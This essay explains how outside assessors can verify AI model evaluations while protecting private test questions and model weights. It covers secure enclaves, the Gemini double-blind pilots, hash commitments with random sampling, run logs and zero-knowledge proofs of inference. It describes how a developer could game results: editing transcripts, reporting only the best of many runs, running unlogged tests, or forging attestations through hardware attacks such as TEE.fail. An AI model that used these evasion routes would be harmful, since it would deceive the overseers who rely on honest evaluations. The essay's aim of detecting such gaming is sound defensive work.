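A cascad reviewer has nothing to hide from the economist. An assessor of AI models often has private test questions, and the company has a model it will not hand over. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this problem with sets. Let P_M be the information the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information the evaluator requires from the owner. Let P_E and R_M be the same for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's requirements. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

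P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

To test a model, the assessor has to run private test questions through weights that the company keeps private. Usually the assessor sends the questions to the company's servers. Bucknall and colleagues note that the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions, and kept the fully private set off OpenAI's servers.

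Companies can promise not to store the questions, but leaks are common enough to be a concern even when no one is dishonest. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had seen benchmark data in training. Companies also worry about giving outsiders access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported project, list seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords, and access that continues after an evaluation has ended.

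### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed environment inside a computer, whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. The chip's manufacturer puts a unique secret into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

Trask and colleagues describe how two parties can use a secure enclave. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. The chip also takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, then signs the list of fingerprints. This signed list is called an attestation. The company and the assessor each give the chip a fresh random number to include in the attestation, so nobody can pass off an old one as new. Each then compares the fingerprints with those of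 the software they agreed on, and sends in its secrets only if every one matches.

A matching fingerprint is useful only if people know what the program it identifies does. The source code should therefore be public, and anyone who compiles it should get exactly the same file. One honest person who gets a different file can then expose a substitution.

In the classic example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Both read a short program that compares two numbers, reports who entered the larger one, and deletes everything. They use the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running this program, then type in their figures.

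AI evaluations are harder to check because the programs are secret as well as the data. The company doesn't want to show the code that runs its model, and the assessor may want to hide how it scores answers. Trask and colleagues propose that each side redact its sensitive code. Software in the enclave would then confirm that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which are ordinary operations such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers and cannot send data out. Both sides would have to approve before anything runs.

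### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried an early version with GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and five rows of a biology dataset. Both the model and the data were public, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops the software. The trial uncovered missing features without putting confidential information at risk.

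In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first pilots with real secrets on both sides. The pilots used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google released in 2025. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the problem these evaluations address to a student seeing the exam questions in advance.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with prompts from the reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff judge them. In a second pilot, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators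 never saw the weights, and Google never saw the prompts or replies.

Each evaluation ran on a single NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, but this figure comes from earlier work by NVIDIA, not the pilots. They found legal agreements and code review much more burdensome than computing. They do not report the pilots' hours, spending or scores, and they all work for organisations that took part. The pilots are therefore evidence that a large company and an outside evaluator will trust an enclave with real secrets, but they reveal little about whether hidden questions change the results.

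### Weaknesses of enclaves

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemini pilots fell short of the full design. Google's code for running the model used proprietary components, and rewriting them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or confine it to approved functions. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system in the enclave, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

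The last point is the most serious. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not collude against them. Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test, so the main safeguard depended partly on the company that was not supposed to see the questions. Nothing suggests that Google looked at them. A later pilot could run on another company's cloud, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with its model's weights.

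Physical attacks are another weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems, and an attacker could use such keys to forge an attestation. The attack requires physical access, which the server's owner has. It casts doubt on Trask and colleagues' claim that a provider could not recover the data even by inspecting the memory. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the H100's attestation does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

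The largest models are also too big for one chip and would need many linked machines that all attest to their software. Nobody has yet run an evaluation like this on that scale. But companies have their own reasons to develop the technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes similar tools for protecting the company's model weights and its customers' data.

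An enclave could also hold records of past tests. The company would supply its transcripts, the assessor would supply a secret scoring program, and the enclave would release only totals. This would be useful when the transcripts are customers' conversations. The totals would need rules like the French ones on business data. Otherwise, an assessor could ask how many of 1,000 transcripts contained a dangerous answer, then ask again with one transcript removed, and the difference would reveal whether that transcript contained one.

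*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) treats verifying the inputs and keeping them private as separate tasks. An enclave can prove that the agreed program ran, but if the company edits its transcripts before uploading them, the program will score the edited versions.

### Committing to transcripts and checking a sample

A company can make later edits to a file detectable by publishing a commitment built on a hash function, a standard procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string, often of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a second file with the same string.

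For a large set of transcripts, the company hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains. It publishes only that final hash. To prove later that one transcript was in a set of 100,000, it shows the transcript and 17 other hashes, from which the assessor can recompute the published hash. The company should add random characters to each file before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could guess the content of a very short file, such as "pass" or "fail", and test the guess against its hash.

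The assessor now picks 300 transcripts at random and asks to see them. The company could not have known which ones to leave alone. If it had altered 1% of the transcripts after publishing the commitment, each pick would have a 99% chance of missing them, and the chance that all 300 picks miss is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

| Share of transcripts altered | Chance that a sample of 300 misses every one |
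|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | About 1 in 5 million |

A sample of 300 transcripts is enough whether the full set contains 10,000 or a million. The sample can miss alterations to a small share of the results, but altering 1% of pass-or-fail results moves the overall score by at most one percentage point. To lower a score from 50% to 42%, a company would have to alter at least 8% of the results, and its chance of avoiding detection would be about 1 in 70 billion.

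The assessor has to choose the sample after the company publishes the commitment. It can select transcripts using a public source of randomness, such as a lottery, so that readers know it did not choose convenient ones either. If the company withholds some of the chosen transcripts as too sensitive, the assessor can count them as altered, much as the Fed assumes the worst about missing loan data.

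Confidentiality is the main reason to use a sample. If the assessor held all the transcripts, a computer could check every hash in seconds. With a sample, the company reveals only 300 transcripts, and the assessor still learns something about the whole set.

### Runs left out before the commitment

Commitments cannot reveal data that a company left out of them. The company that runs a test ten times and keeps the lowest score could publish a commitment to that run alone. Every transcript the assessor checked would match, whether the assessor checked 300 or all of them. The company would get the same eight-point reduction as before, with no chance of failing the check.

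Singh and colleagues, whom Trask and colleagues cite, found that one leading company had tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking of chatbots, received a genuine score for each, and published only the best. A company can also falsify a transcript before computing its hash, and the hash will then match the false version.

The software that runs the tests could reduce both problems by publishing a commitment automatically when each run ends, before anyone has looked at the score. It could number the runs and include in each new entry the hash of the previous one. Removing run 6 would then break the link to run 7, and to hide the break the company would have to replace every later entry, including ones it had already published. Outsiders would see only a list of meaningless strings until an assessor asked to open one.

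Staff could still run a test with the log switched off. Independent records, most obviously of computing use, would help to catch this. If the company's scheduling system shows 1,000 chip-hours of testing and the logged runs account for 700, the assessor can ask about the other 300. The assessor would need access to the scheduling records, and the comparison is only approximate because staff also use chips to debug software.

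Registration in advance deals with omission more directly. Before a test that will inform a release, the company would publish the hash of the model, the number of runs and the scoring rule. If competitors might learn from this plan, the company could publish a cryptographic commitment to it instead and reveal the plan to the assessor later. A dishonest company could run the test privately first and register it only if it liked the result. The assessor can make this harder by waiting until after registration to send a random number that determines which tasks the software selects. The company can still rehearse on the whole pool of tasks, but it can't register a run it has already completed.

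### Proving a calculation without showing it

An assessor with honest transcripts and a complete log may still wonder whether the replies came from the model the company named. In simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues, the most useful evidence that a developer had substituted a response came from the early layers of the model's internal calculations, which companies prefer to hide. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs.

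It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it, but mathematicians have known ways to do so for decades. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. The ordinary method takes 10,000³, or a trillion, multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare

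A × (B × r) with C × r,

which takes only about 300 million. If C is correct, the two sides always agree. If C contains any error, they disagree at least half the time. After 20 random columns, a wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing, and the checker has still done less than 1% of the original work.

The checker in this example can see all three matrices. A zero-knowledge proof applies more elaborate checks to numbers that the prover has committed to and disguised, so the checker learns only whether the claim is true. The random choices in these checks come from hashing the prover's commitments, so the prover cannot choose easy ones and the two sides don't have to be online at the same time.

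The difficulty is how much computing time the prover needs. noze cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with 8 billion parameters. A token is a fragment of text, often most of a word. At that rate, a 1,000-token reply would take about 42 hours to prove. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues reported in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that zero-knowledge checking was still thousands of times slower than running the model.

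### FlashProve and its current cost

Anthropic and researchers at EPFL and MIT, among others, released a much faster system called FlashProve in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a model and can then prove that each reply came from it. Anthropic hopes such proofs will also help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

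FlashProve's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, once for every 16 million or so requests, and that one H100 then proves about 110 tokens per second. It also reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

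Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model. For an evaluation, the company can reduce this by proving only a random sample of replies, since FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has replied. The table applies the published speeds to a test with 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each.

| | All 10,000 requests | A random sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Making the proofs on one H100 | About 26 hours | About 47 minutes |
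| Size of the proofs | 188 gigabytes | 5.6 gigabytes |
| Checking them on 24 processor threads, one proof per thread | About 2.4 hours | About 5 minutes |

So cost is no longer the main obstacle for short questions and answers. The limit on length is a bigger obstacle. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the system accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt, or roughly 750 English words. The transcript of an AI agent that works on a task for hours can be hundreds of times longer, and METR and Apollo want to assess agents most of all.

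The software that checks the proofs must also be checked. The developers used Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, to show that their method accepts only true claims. They provide a slow checker covered by the Lean proof and a fast one for daily use, and the two agreed on every test proof. However, Pogorelec notes that the developers do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. Anthropic, an AI company, built the tool, but the code is public, so an assessor who distrusts the company can inspect the checker or write another.

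Assessors who need less secrecy or can accept less certainty can use methods that require less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes lighter proofs because full ones require so much computation from the prover. The system in *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates text, and another party can check them later with a fraction of the original computation. That party must have the model, so the method would suit an assessor working inside the company better than a member of the public.

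A proof that a reply came from certain weights is also useful after the assessment. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes interest in proving which version of a model is running, so that an auditor can tell whether it is still the version that outsiders evaluated. This would not have resolved the UK institute's doubt about GPT-5.5, because OpenAI changed the model's safeguards after the test, and safeguards often include separate programs that filter a model's inputs and outputs. The company would have to commit to those programs as well as the weights.

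### The five questions applied to cascad and the Gemini pilots

| Question | cascad | Gemini pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays? | The researcher applies and pays a fee; CASD covers part of the cost | Google and its partners agreed to take part |
| Can anyone compel access? | No, though a journal can ask for a certificate | No |
| How does the assessor check completeness? | It does not; it uses the data the researcher used | Through the attestation, although AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code |
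| Can a second party re-run the analysis? | Yes, this is the purpose of the service | Another evaluator could, if Google agreed |
| Who decides what to publish? | The researcher receives the certificate and can apparently keep a bad result private | The two sides agree in advance who receives the results |

### From the assessor's word to a second team

Each method in the table adds a check to the ones above it, and a company and an assessor can stop adding checks when the cost or the risk of a leak becomes too high.

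| Step | What happens | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assessor's word | An outsider reads the records and reports a conclusion | A claim that nobody outside the company has examined |
| 2. A certified re-run | A certifier runs the same code on the same data | Slips in calculation, and published figures that the data do not produce |
| 3. A commitment and a random sample | The company publishes a hash, and the assessor opens 300 transcripts | Later changes to 1% or more of the transcripts, with about 95% confidence |
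| 4. Registration and run logs | The company declares important tests in advance and logs the rest automatically | Quietly dropping a registered or logged run |
| 5. An attested enclave or a zero-knowledge proof | Hardware or mathematics shows which model and program ran | A substitute model or an altered scoring program, if the hardware or proof system is sound |
| 6. A full re-run by a second team | Other assessors receive the records, choose their own methods and repeat the tests | Mistakes and judgements peculiar to the first team |

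The steps do not become steadily more expensive. Hashing 10,000 transcripts costs almost nothing, and cascad charges economists a few thousand euros at most. Registration costs little, but the company can no longer decide afterwards which tests counted. Only the fifth step still needs new technology, at least for the largest models and for long transcripts.

Only the sixth step tests judgement. A certifier could have re-run either York's or Oregon's code on Medtronic's data and found nothing wrong, even though the two teams reached different conclusions. A second team still needs the fourth step, because that team relies on the same company files as the first team.
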